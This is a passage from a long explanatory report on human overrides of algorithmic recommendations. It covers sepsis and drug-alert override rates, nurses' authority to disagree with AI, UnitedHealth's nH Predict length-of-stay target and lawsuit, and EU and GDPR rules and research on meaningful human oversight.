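Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and the hospital's alert system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys couldn't cope with the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge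 nurse insisted, but Hart refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid.

A hospital spokesperson said they could not comment on a specific case, so the details come from Hart. The spokesperson added that the hospital sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. Scientific American does not report whether the woman had sepsis or how she fared later, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done to her. Still, the doctor's decision is some evidence that Hart's objection was sound.

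Hart objected to the treatment, while Beebe objected to the prediction. The Nevada alert may have been right about sepsis, since low blood pressure is one of its signs. A more accurate model would therefore have helped Beebe's patient but perhaps not Hart's. If a hospital records only whether staff accepted or dismissed an alert, it can't distinguish a wrong prediction from a correct one with a dangerous standard response.

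### Why a good alert can be wrong most of the time

Suppose 1,000 patients come to an emergency department and 20 of them have sepsis. If the software flags 85 percent of the patients with sepsis and 10 percent of the others, it flags 17 patients who have sepsis and 98 who don't. Only 17 of the 115 alerts, or about 15 percent, are correct.

Now imagine a perfect clinician who always knows whether a flagged patient has sepsis. She would act on the 17 correct alerts and override the 98 false alarms:

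Perfect clinician's override rate = false alarms ÷ all alerts = 98 ÷ 115 = 85 percent

The table shows how this rate changes with the patients and the threshold.

| 1,000 patients | Correct alerts | False alarms | Sepsis cases missed by the alert | Perfect clinician's override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% have sepsis | 17 | 98 | 3 | 85% |
| 20% have sepsis | 170 | 80 | 30 | 32% |
| 2% have sepsis, higher threshold | 12 | about 29 | 8 | 71% |

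In the second row, the alert is as good at telling sick patients from healthy ones as in the first, and the clinician is still perfect. Her override rate drops from 85 to 32 percent only because sepsis is more common among the patients. An intensive care unit and an ordinary emergency department could easily differ in this way. The third row assumes a higher threshold makes the software flag 60 percent of patients with sepsis and 3 percent of the others. Staff get 69 fewer false alarms, but the software misses five more patients with sepsis.

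A tired clinician who dismissed 98 of the 115 alerts without looking at the patients would also have an override rate of 85 percent, but she would dismiss an average of 14 or 15 of the 17 correct ones. A cap on overrides could be just as harmful. If the cap were 15 percent, the upper end of the American prison standard, the perfect clinician could override only 17 alerts, and 81 patients without sepsis would have to go through the protocol.

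The calculation also depends on what staff must do when an alert appears. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false positives. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which he said takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams.

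If the required response is only to check the patient, even a perfect clinician might never override an alert, because she has to check before she knows it is false. At five minutes each, the 98 false alarms in the example would still take her more than eight hours.

### Checking overrides against patients' charts

Medication alerts appear when a doctor prescribes something that may be unsafe, such as a drug that interacts with another or a dose too high for someone with weak kidneys. A pharmacist or doctor usually judges whether an override was appropriate by reading the patient's chart and comparing the decision with published guidelines. Overriding an interaction alert may be appropriate, for instance, if the patient has already tolerated the combination and the doctor plans to monitor its effects.

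*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined results from multiple studies and estimated that clinicians overrode 79.8 percent of drug-interaction alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. The share of overrides that were inappropriate varied much more, from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent, so a hospital's override rate of about 80 percent is almost no evidence of whether its doctors are right to override these alerts.

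Older studies show that the differences within one hospital can be large. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies published up to 2019. One, by Wong and colleagues, followed overrides in intensive care in 2016 and 2017 and counted definite and potential adverse drug events (injuries from medicines). The table gives that study's results for four types of alert.

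| Alert type | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Adverse events per 100 appropriate overrides | Adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 84% | 83% | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Drug interaction | 92% | 82% | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Dose | 97% | 44% | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Kidney function | 97% | 88% | 0 | 30.8 |

Clinicians overrode dose alerts and kidney alerts equally often, but more than half of the dose overrides were inappropriate, compared with about one in eight of the kidney overrides. The few inappropriate kidney overrides led to harm more often than any other kind of inappropriate override in the table, which is a reason to keep the kidney alert on even though most overrides of it were appropriate.

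Across all types of alert, Wong and colleagues found 16.5 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Patients with inappropriate overrides also stayed in intensive care about two days longer. Some of this difference may have other causes, such as how ill the patients were. Reviewers who can see from the chart that a patient came to harm may also be more likely to judge the override inappropriate.

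Clinicians can override serious alerts less often than other alerts, but with a much smaller share of those overrides being appropriate. Edrees, Amato and Wong (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, studied more than 16,000 drug-interaction alerts in a newly installed commercial system. Clinicians overrode nearly 96 percent of the alerts, and reviewers judged 45.4 percent of the overrides appropriate. For high-priority interactions, clinicians overrode 87 percent of alerts, and reviewers judged only 0.5 percent of those overrides appropriate. There were 5.1 adverse drug events for every 100 overrides.

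Results from one hospital may not apply to another. In Nanji, Seger and Slight (2018), *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, nearly all overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of kidney alerts were not, the opposite of what Wong and colleagues found in intensive care. The Nanji study covered almost 340,000 overrides at one institution with an older, home-built system.

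### Correct warnings that don't matter for the patient

An alert can be medically correct but irrelevant to a particular patient. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), pharmacists at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany reviewed 647 alerts, nearly all of which the software had classed as severe. They judged 535 correct in content, but only 105 relevant to the patient. For example, candesartan and spironolactone can together raise potassium to dangerous levels, but the pharmacists rated an alert about this combination irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal.

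By the pharmacists' assessment, a clinician who made no mistakes would have overridden 84 percent of these alerts, almost the same share as in the sepsis example. The hospital had customised the software and turned off most types of alert before using it. Bauer and colleagues assessed only the alerts, so their figures measure how often an override would have been justified and not how often doctors responded correctly.

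The pharmacists also made 244 interventions to improve patients' medication. Of these, 158 were unrelated to any alert, so reviewing override rates would not have revealed the problems they addressed.

Doctors and other prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital overrode 98.9 percent of 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023 (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*). Many of these alerts seem unnecessary. Fewer than 10 percent involved the exact drug listed as the patient's allergy, and the rest involved related drugs. In 70 percent of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52 percent the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy.

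But the prescribers may not have been weighing each alert. They overrode 98.7 percent of alerts for an exact match, about the same as for looser matches. They also overrode 98.5 percent of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, compared with 98.9 percent of the others. In a review of earlier research, *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue that similar override rates for every type of alert are a stronger sign of alert fatigue than a high rate alone. Alert fatigue means that staff stop engaging properly with alerts because there are too many or too few that matter.

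The Alabama study doesn't show whether the overrides were right, because its researchers relied on records of which drugs patients had been given instead of reviewing each case. A patient who had received a drug before may have reacted badly to it. The most common reason recorded for an override was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but doctors told the researchers informally that they often chose a meaningless reason, such as the default option. Requiring staff to give reasons for overrides produces poor evidence when they have to do it dozens of times.

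Chart reviews like those done at other hospitals are slow and depend on what staff wrote down, which may be why they are uncommon. Ray and colleagues found that only 3 of 22 earlier reviews reported how often overrides were appropriate or inappropriate, although the override rate was among the most common measures.

### Overrides that aren't disagreements

Some overrides only postpone a decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) covers an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, and in 650 of those overrides they said they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible steps before changing someone's medication, and a doctor who took them might still follow the advice at the next visit.

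Staff also override alerts that appear at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital's screening of its alerts, which found one that appeared when doctors began checking a patient's home medications before the pharmacists had finished their part. Dismissing it was reasonable, and retraining doctors to take alerts seriously would not have fixed its timing.

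Override rates also depend on how forceful the alert is. At a specialist hospital that checks prescriptions before issuing them, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9 percent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2 percent and reminders stopped 1 percent, according to *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026). The categories cover different problems, so some of the gap may reflect how serious each problem was. Still, a hospital could probably cut its override rate substantially by making reminders mandatory, even if they became no more accurate.

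### Do the alerts help patients?

Drug-interaction alerts change what doctors prescribe, but it is unclear whether patients benefit. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) covers eight studies with control groups, seven of them randomised trials, with 43,413 patients in total. The alerts had a modest effect on prescribing and no significant effect on deaths or on the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The odds of a harmful interaction could plausibly be anywhere from 44 percent lower with alerts to 34 percent higher, so the alerts could still have a useful benefit.

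One reason for the weak results may be that serious harm from interactions is rare. In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 charts from five Australian hospitals and found 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200, or about 0.5 percent, harmed the patient. If a system had alerted doctors to every potential interaction, more than 99 percent of the alerts would have been for interactions that did no harm. Doctors can't respond only to the harmful ones because they don't know in advance which those are.

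The evidence for Composer is more encouraging. Brooks reports that researchers compared more than 6,000 sepsis patients at two UC San Diego emergency departments before and after its launch, and found that deaths in hospital were 17 percent lower afterward. Compliance with the sepsis bundle rose by 10 percent, but this is weaker evidence of better care because there are doubts about whether compliance saves lives.

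A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other changes at the same hospitals caused the difference. The earlier period lasted 705 days from January 2021 and included some of the worst months of the COVID-19 pandemic, while the later one lasted only 145 days. A randomised trial across several health systems would be much more convincing.

If Composer did save lives, the way the hospital introduced it may have mattered as much as the model. For nine months, the developers ran it without showing staff the results, to find its mistakes and adjust it. Bedside nurses helped design the message. The team also aimed the tool at uncertain cases, because staff would already suspect sepsis in someone with a fever, a racing heart and low blood pressure. Emergency nurses there care for at most four patients each, so they have more time to consider an alert than nurses at many hospitals. They could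 also decide that an alert needed no further action, so the result supports warning staff rather than requiring them to treat every patient the software flags.

Other sepsis tools have a more mixed record. Hospitals across the United States adopted a model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, but later evaluations found it much less accurate than advertised, according to Scientific American. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the model and that a second version performs better.

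Some developers have tried to include nurses' private information in their tools. Researchers at Columbia University built a tool called Concern, which estimates a patient's risk from how often nurses check on them and from notes such as "seems off". Nurses who notice something that isn't in the laboratory results can therefore affect the score without having to override it. Becker's Hospital Review reports that in early results Concern warned of a patient's decline 5 to 26 hours sooner than traditional methods.

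### How free nurses are to disagree

National Nurses United, an American union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses about AI. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 24 percent said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those nurses, 17 percent said they could override the algorithm, 34 percent needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31 percent were not allowed to override it.

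So about 16 percent of all the nurses surveyed had received advice that they thought was bad but couldn't reject on their own authority. The true share among American nurses may be lower, because the union campaigns on this issue and nurses with complaints may have been more likely to respond. The survey also records what nurses believed the rules were, and hospitals may describe the same rules differently, as the UC Davis dispute shows. But nurses who wrongly believe they can't override an alert are no more likely to override it than nurses who are right.

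More recent evidence is mostly about surveillance and responsibility. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports a 2026 survey in which 65 percent of hospital nursing professionals said their behaviour was being tracked. In *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (The Markup, 2026), call-centre nurses at Kaiser Permanente said that monitoring tools and AI put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety. Neither source measures overrides, but a nurse who thinks her managers are monitoring her speed has a reason not to spend time disputing an alert.

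In *AI Comes for Nursing*, Wells and Park (2026) argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes a mistake. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published the report in November 2026. It opens with "Susan", a fictional nurse whose shift combines several real nurses' experiences. Wells and Park drew on focus groups with nurses, which are a good way to discover such problems but can't show how common they are. For the claim about responsibility, they cite a 2024 union survey and the Scientific American article that includes Hart's story, so their report isn't independent confirmation of either.

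Nurses can also defer to an algorithm too readily when no one is pressuring them to. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a Michigan hospital, told The Wall Street Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Researchers had a similar worry about hotline workers hired after Allegheny County introduced its tool.

Nurses sometimes object to a whole tool rather than a single alert. In 2023, UC Davis began testing the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked patients' vital signs, on a cancer ward. Beebe, who was also a union representative there, told Scientific American that the device's alerts were vague and that nurses noticed problems in very sick patients much faster than it did. The hospital said it decided not to adopt the BioButton because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitors.

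## An insurer's target for staying close to predicted lengths of care

After a stroke or a broken hip, many older Americans move from hospital to a nursing home for a few weeks of therapy and skilled nursing. Private insurers pay for much of this care through Medicare Advantage, a version of Medicare that they run under contract with the government. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020 to manage such care. naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient will stay, and in 2023 it set a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the estimates. This target discouraged only longer stays, whereas the American prison standard treats both too many and too few overrides as a problem.

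Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, used internal documents and interviews with former employees to describe the program. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and other medical problems, and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The program compares the patient with similar people in a database of 6 million and estimates the length of stay, the therapy required and the help needed at home. It predicted a stay of 17 days for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing.

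That figure reflects how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that people also leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. If many earlier patients left for those reasons, the program will predict short stays for people like them.

### Who can extend a stay

UnitedHealth gave its own account of the process in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a filing in a lawsuit over the tool. Case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists. They may approve further care but not deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that the care is necessary refers the case to a medical director, a physician who decides under Medicare's criteria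 without relying on nH Predict. naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. Coordinators use the predictions to plan patients' discharge and to help choose when to review whether care should continue.

The tool could therefore shorten stays even if UnitedHealth is right that it never denies care, because it influences when someone asks whether payment should end. Pressure on coordinators also matters, because when a coordinator doesn't approve more days, the case goes to the only people who can refuse the extra days.

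Some evidence also suggests that physicians used the predictions. In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Ross and Herman found that a naviHealth medical director cited this estimate when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer, a different company, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still couldn't dress or use the bathroom without help. A federal judge later ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

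In 2021, naviHealth staff complained that physicians were denying longer stays to patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." naviHealth told STAT that it was unaware of the complaints and that it trains physicians to read the whole file.

### From 3 percent to 1 percent

According to the documents that Ross and Herman obtained, the target for case managers was to keep stays within 3 percent of the predicted days in 2022 and within less than 1 percent in 2023. naviHealth calculated the difference across all of a case manager's patients, so under the 2023 target, ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay about 101 days in total.

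One case manager had 27 patients. If nH Predict had given each of them 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and the target would have let the case manager exceed it by fewer than 5 days for the whole group. An association of nursing homes told a Senate inquiry about a patient with a predicted stay of 13.2 days who needed intravenous medicine for another 16 days. In a group like this one, those 16 days would be more than three times the allowance, so the case manager would miss the target unless other patients left early.

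The two targets are hard to compare because the 2023 document included "short stays", in which patients quickly returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, and the 2022 document didn't mention them. Including short stays meant that a patient's relapse could improve a case manager's figures. If a patient was predicted to stay 17 days but went back to hospital after 3, the case manager gained 14 days to use for others. The 1 percent target may therefore have been less of a tightening than it appears.

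Former case managers said that missing the target could get them disciplined or fired, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. naviHealth fired one of them, an occupational therapist, Amber Lynch, in 2023. Lynch said this was for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing paperwork late, so her case doesn't show that missing the target alone would get someone fired. Other former staff said that managers questioned whether employees who repeatedly sought longer stays needed retraining. A training document included a response for case managers to use when a nurse thought it was unsafe for a patient to leave. They were to point out that the projection was based on similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

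naviHealth told STAT that the 1 percent target used company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. If case managers missed it, supervisors would look into the reasons, and nobody would apply it to an individual patient's care. UnitedHealth called it false that naviHealth gave employees incentives to use a tool to deny care.

In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth denied all the allegations in the complaint's paragraph about the target and the discipline of staff. That paragraph combines several claims, so the denial doesn't show which ones the company disputes. UnitedHealth was probably not denying that any target existed, since naviHealth's spokesperson had explained the target to STAT.

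Limits on long stays have a reasonable purpose. Nursing homes used to make large profits by keeping patients as long as possible, and sometimes billed Medicare for unnecessary care. Most patients would also rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. Several former employees found nH Predict helpful and objected only to how managers used it.

### What a small deviation can show

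A case manager who stays within 1 percent of the predicted lengths of care has met the target, but her figures can't show whether the predictions were right. If she has ten patients with predicted stays of 10 days and each stays 10 days, she meets the target even if some needed more care and others less.

| Days the patients need | What the case manager does | Days paid for | Deviation | Needed days not paid for |
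|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 each | Follows every prediction | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| 6 for five patients, 14 for the others | Follows every prediction | 100 | 0% | 20 |
| 6 for five patients, 14 for the others | Gives each patient the right number | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 for five patients, 14 for the others | Allows one extra day in total | 101 | 1% | 19 |

In the second row, the tool's prediction is wrong for every patient, and the insurer pays for 20 days of unneeded care while refusing to cover 20 days that patients need. In the third row, the case manager departs from all ten predictions, so her override rate is 100 percent, but her deviation is zero because the longer and shorter stays cancel out.

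The last row is the most worrying for anyone checking the tool. The patients need 120 days and the tool predicts 100, but the records show 101, so the predictions look almost perfect. Actual stays can't test a prediction if staff ended those stays to match it. If naviHealth adds such stays to its database, later predictions will also be too short. ICE had a similar problem when it changed its detention tool's scoring to fit officers' decisions, although here the decisions moved towards the tool's predictions.

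A better test would count patients' falls and returns to hospital after they leave. Independent clinicians who haven't seen the predictions could also judge how long a sample of patients needed to stay.

### Appeals as a signal of error

Patients can appeal to contractors, independent of the insurer, that decide coverage disputes for Medicare. Ross and Herman report that fast-track appeals against Medicare Advantage plans' decisions to end rehabilitation care rose from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022. These figures cover the whole industry, and enrolment also grew. Federal records showed that plans or independent reviewers eventually overturned most denials of skilled nursing care, presumably counting only those that patients appealed.

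In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs make the much stronger claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate and that UnitedHealth knows it. They also allege "upon information and belief" that more than 90 percent of denials are reversed through internal appeals or by administrative judges. That legal phrase means that a party believes something but can't yet prove it. UnitedHealth denies this second allegation and says it seems to refer to data from the whole market.

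The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, but the source they cite covers plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021, not Medicare Advantage plans.

Even if both figures were right, they wouldn't establish a 90 percent error rate. Out of 10,000 denials, patients would appeal 20 and win 18. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980, so if every appeal was decided correctly, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 18 to 9,998. The figures also leave out predictions that were too long, because patients don't appeal when an insurer pays for more care than they need.

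Patients who appeal probably differ from those who don't, so appeals could make denials look better or worse than they are. Patients with strong cases, or with relatives who can spend days on the phone, may be more likely to appeal, which would make denials look worse. But some of the sickest patients can't appeal or die before the process ends, and their denials may be among the worst.

The same patient can also appeal several times. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor, was recovering from brain surgery when naviHealth began denying payment for his nursing home stay in July 2022. His wife won two appeals and lost the third, so he lost his coverage even though two-thirds of his denials were reversed. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day.

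One former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the company could start another review. naviHealth said it may issue another denial because it disagrees with the contractor or because an obstacle to going home is gone, for example once the patient has a wheelchair ramp.

Managers also tracked the number of appeals for each case manager. Lynch said that her supervisor told her she had too many and asked whether she was finding out why patients appealed. naviHealth says it asks for patients' reasons in order to improve its services. But appeals usually lengthened stays by several days, so a case manager trying to meet the length-of-stay target had another reason to discourage them. A fall in appeals could therefore mean either that denials had become more accurate or that patients had become more reluctant to challenge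 them.

### What the lawsuit will decide

The plaintiffs sued in November 2023, and in February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims are for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith. UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the court must determine whether the company kept that promise.

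UnitedHealth argued that it shouldn't have to disclose how it measured coordinators' performance, since only physicians can deny care. Magistrate judge Shannon Elkins disagreed. Her *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) required the company to produce documents on coordinators' evaluation, pay and discipline going back to November 2017. These documents could show how managers enforced the target. She postponed deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

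Elkins also cited a 2024 report by Senate staff, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Given the timing, nH Predict may have contributed, but naviHealth also brought its own reviewers and procedures, so the increase can't be attributed to the tool alone.

One theory of damages in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) is that customers overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the human review they had been promised. On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator.

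Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 18 September 2026, includes no ruling on the merits or on whether the case can proceed as a class action. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs' class action motion and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027, but in September the court asked both sides to propose further extensions. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar suit in Kentucky (*Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2023).

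The Minnesota case could end without anyone establishing how accurate nH Predict is. The contract claims concern who made the decisions, so either side could win whether or not the tool's predictions were good. Elkins also declined to make UnitedHealth hand over the tool's data, rules or source code.

### Rules for insurers that use algorithms

In 1987, a federal court ruled in *Fox v. Bowen* that nursing home patients were entitled to an individual assessment of their need for physical therapy, and that Medicare's intermediaries could not use unauthorised blanket rules to deny therapy. Under a similar principle that Medicare has applied to software since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual's circumstances and can't rely on an algorithm that ignores them. CMS told Ross and Herman that insurers may use a tool to predict the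 length of a stay, but may not end care based on the prediction alone. A qualified clinician must first reassess the patient. CMS can fine insurers that break the rules. It can also stop them from enrolling new members, but rarely does.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary. An algorithm may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and insurers that use one must ensure that it takes into account the patient's own clinical circumstances. The law probably has little effect on Medicare Advantage, because federal rules override most state regulation of those plans.

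naviHealth loosened some of its practices before the federal rule took effect. UnitedHealth told the Minnesota court that coordinators had stopped using nH Predict in May 2023 when deciding whether to approve care in advance. In November 2023, naviHealth also let front-line staff approve rehabilitation for some patients whose requests had previously gone straight to a physician, such as permanent nursing home residents. Employees said physicians had almost always denied those requests. naviHealth disputed that and attributed the change to an internal review.

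Neither the federal rule nor SB 1120 clearly addresses a target like naviHealth's. Both regulate how an insurer reaches a denial, and UnitedHealth maintains that its physicians already assess every patient individually. An insurer could meet the requirement for individual assessment and still penalise coordinators who approve extra days, and the physician reviewing a case may not know that the coordinator had a target.

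## Laws that require or protect the power to override

American rules for insurers control who may deny care, but they do little to protect an employee who disagrees with the software and fears for her job. Some other laws address such disagreement more directly. The European Union requires makers of high-risk AI to include a way to override it, and restricts decisions in which no person plays a real part. California's legislature passed a bill in 2026 that would have stopped employers from punishing health workers for overriding AI, but the governor vetoed it. Some nurses have instead bargained for protection through their unions.

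### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, welfare, policing, migration and the courts. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. In any given case, she must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She must also be able to halt it safely with a stop button or similar control.

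The article explicitly mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. Companies must supply the system in a way that lets overseers remain aware of this tendency, particularly when the system gives recommendations for people to act on. An on-screen warning might satisfy this requirement, but people who know about automation bias can still rely on the system too much.

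Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. Unlike a deference rule, this requirement makes agreeing with the algorithm take more work than rejecting it.

Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. This requirement would have been useful in the Polish job centres where managers discouraged or banned overrides. Neither article specifies how long an overseer should have for each case, though a regulator might decide that "support" includes enough time. Neither article protects overseers from discipline if an override turns out badly.

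A system can therefore offer every ability that Article 14 lists and still have overseers who hardly use them, like the officers in ICE's New York office.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until then, there will be little practical evidence of how strictly regulators interpret "effective" oversight.

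### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

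Because the rule says "solely", an organisation could avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited this workaround in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the company gave only a general outline, saying that the details were a trade secret and that its customers made the actual decisions.

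The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, the applicant might not have been able to get an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain it, since it hadn't refused the loan. In 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that people affected by such decisions can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data.

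A low override rate can be evidence that a lender draws strongly on a score. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice relied on the referring German court's finding that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases, which means that banks almost never overrode poor scores.

The overall override rate could easily have been misleading, though. A bank, for example, might treat a good score as advice to lend and a poor one as advice to refuse.

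| 1,000 applicants | Bank lends | Bank refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 900 with good scores | 600 | 300 |
| 100 with poor scores | 2 | 98 |

The bank departs from the score in 302 cases, an override rate of about 30 percent. But 98 of the 100 people with poor scores don't get a loan, so the score effectively determines the decision for them. The overall rate overstates how much human judgement affects their cases, so a court should look at the override rate for the people the score harms.

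Even a rate of 2 percent among those people wouldn't show whether loan officers were relying on the score. They might study each applicant's finances first, form their own view, and then find that it nearly always matches the score. Comparing applicants on either side of the bank's cut-off, as Albright did with Kentucky defendants, would help to show whether the score affects their decisions. If refusals jump from 35 percent just above the cut-off to 95 percent just below it, among people whose finances are otherwise alike, the score determines the outcome in about 60 of every 100 cases near the cut-off.

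The SCHUFA ruling concerned a score that one company sold to another, so it doesn't necessarily mean that every influential recommendation counts as an automated decision. The EDPS takes a broader view in its 2025 briefing, which offers practical advice rather than legal interpretation. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to presume that the system is acting on its own, and to organise oversight accordingly. This seems sensible because it makes organisations plan for the errors that their staff are likely to miss.

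### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that laws like these can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world: 23 laws or proposed laws, 8 guidance documents, and 10 documents about American criminal justice scores and Allegheny County's screening tool. The policies restrict decisions made solely by algorithms, give people discretion to override the algorithm, or require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concludes that most of the research contradicts the assumption behind all three approaches that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes.

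If human oversight is ineffective, it does more harm than wasting staff time. A government that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can answer its critics by promising that a person will make the final decision. The promise makes the algorithm easier to adopt but leaves its faults in place. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the employee who failed to intervene. Green calls this a regulatory loophole.

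*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) gives some support to the idea that oversight can make an algorithm more acceptable without improving decisions. In an online experiment, 292 people chose between a prediction from an algorithm and one from another participant. Some had to accept the prediction they chose, while others could adjust it. Participants chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time, although the human predictions were equally accurate. Being able to adjust the prediction made them 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm.

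But the adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. Participants were also less likely to intervene when the recommendation was among the least accurate, though an overseer should be more likely to intervene then. Professionals might adjust better, since a nurse at a bedside or a hotline worker with years of family records has more information than an online participant. The effect on people's willingness to use an algorithm may carry over to them more easily, since it doesn't depend on knowledge of the case.

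The evidence on professionals is more mixed than Green suggests. Most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges did worse than their algorithm. But Allegheny County's hotline workers made up for many scores that were too low, and the Colorado teams seem to have made better choices with a score than without one.

### A burden of proof for agencies

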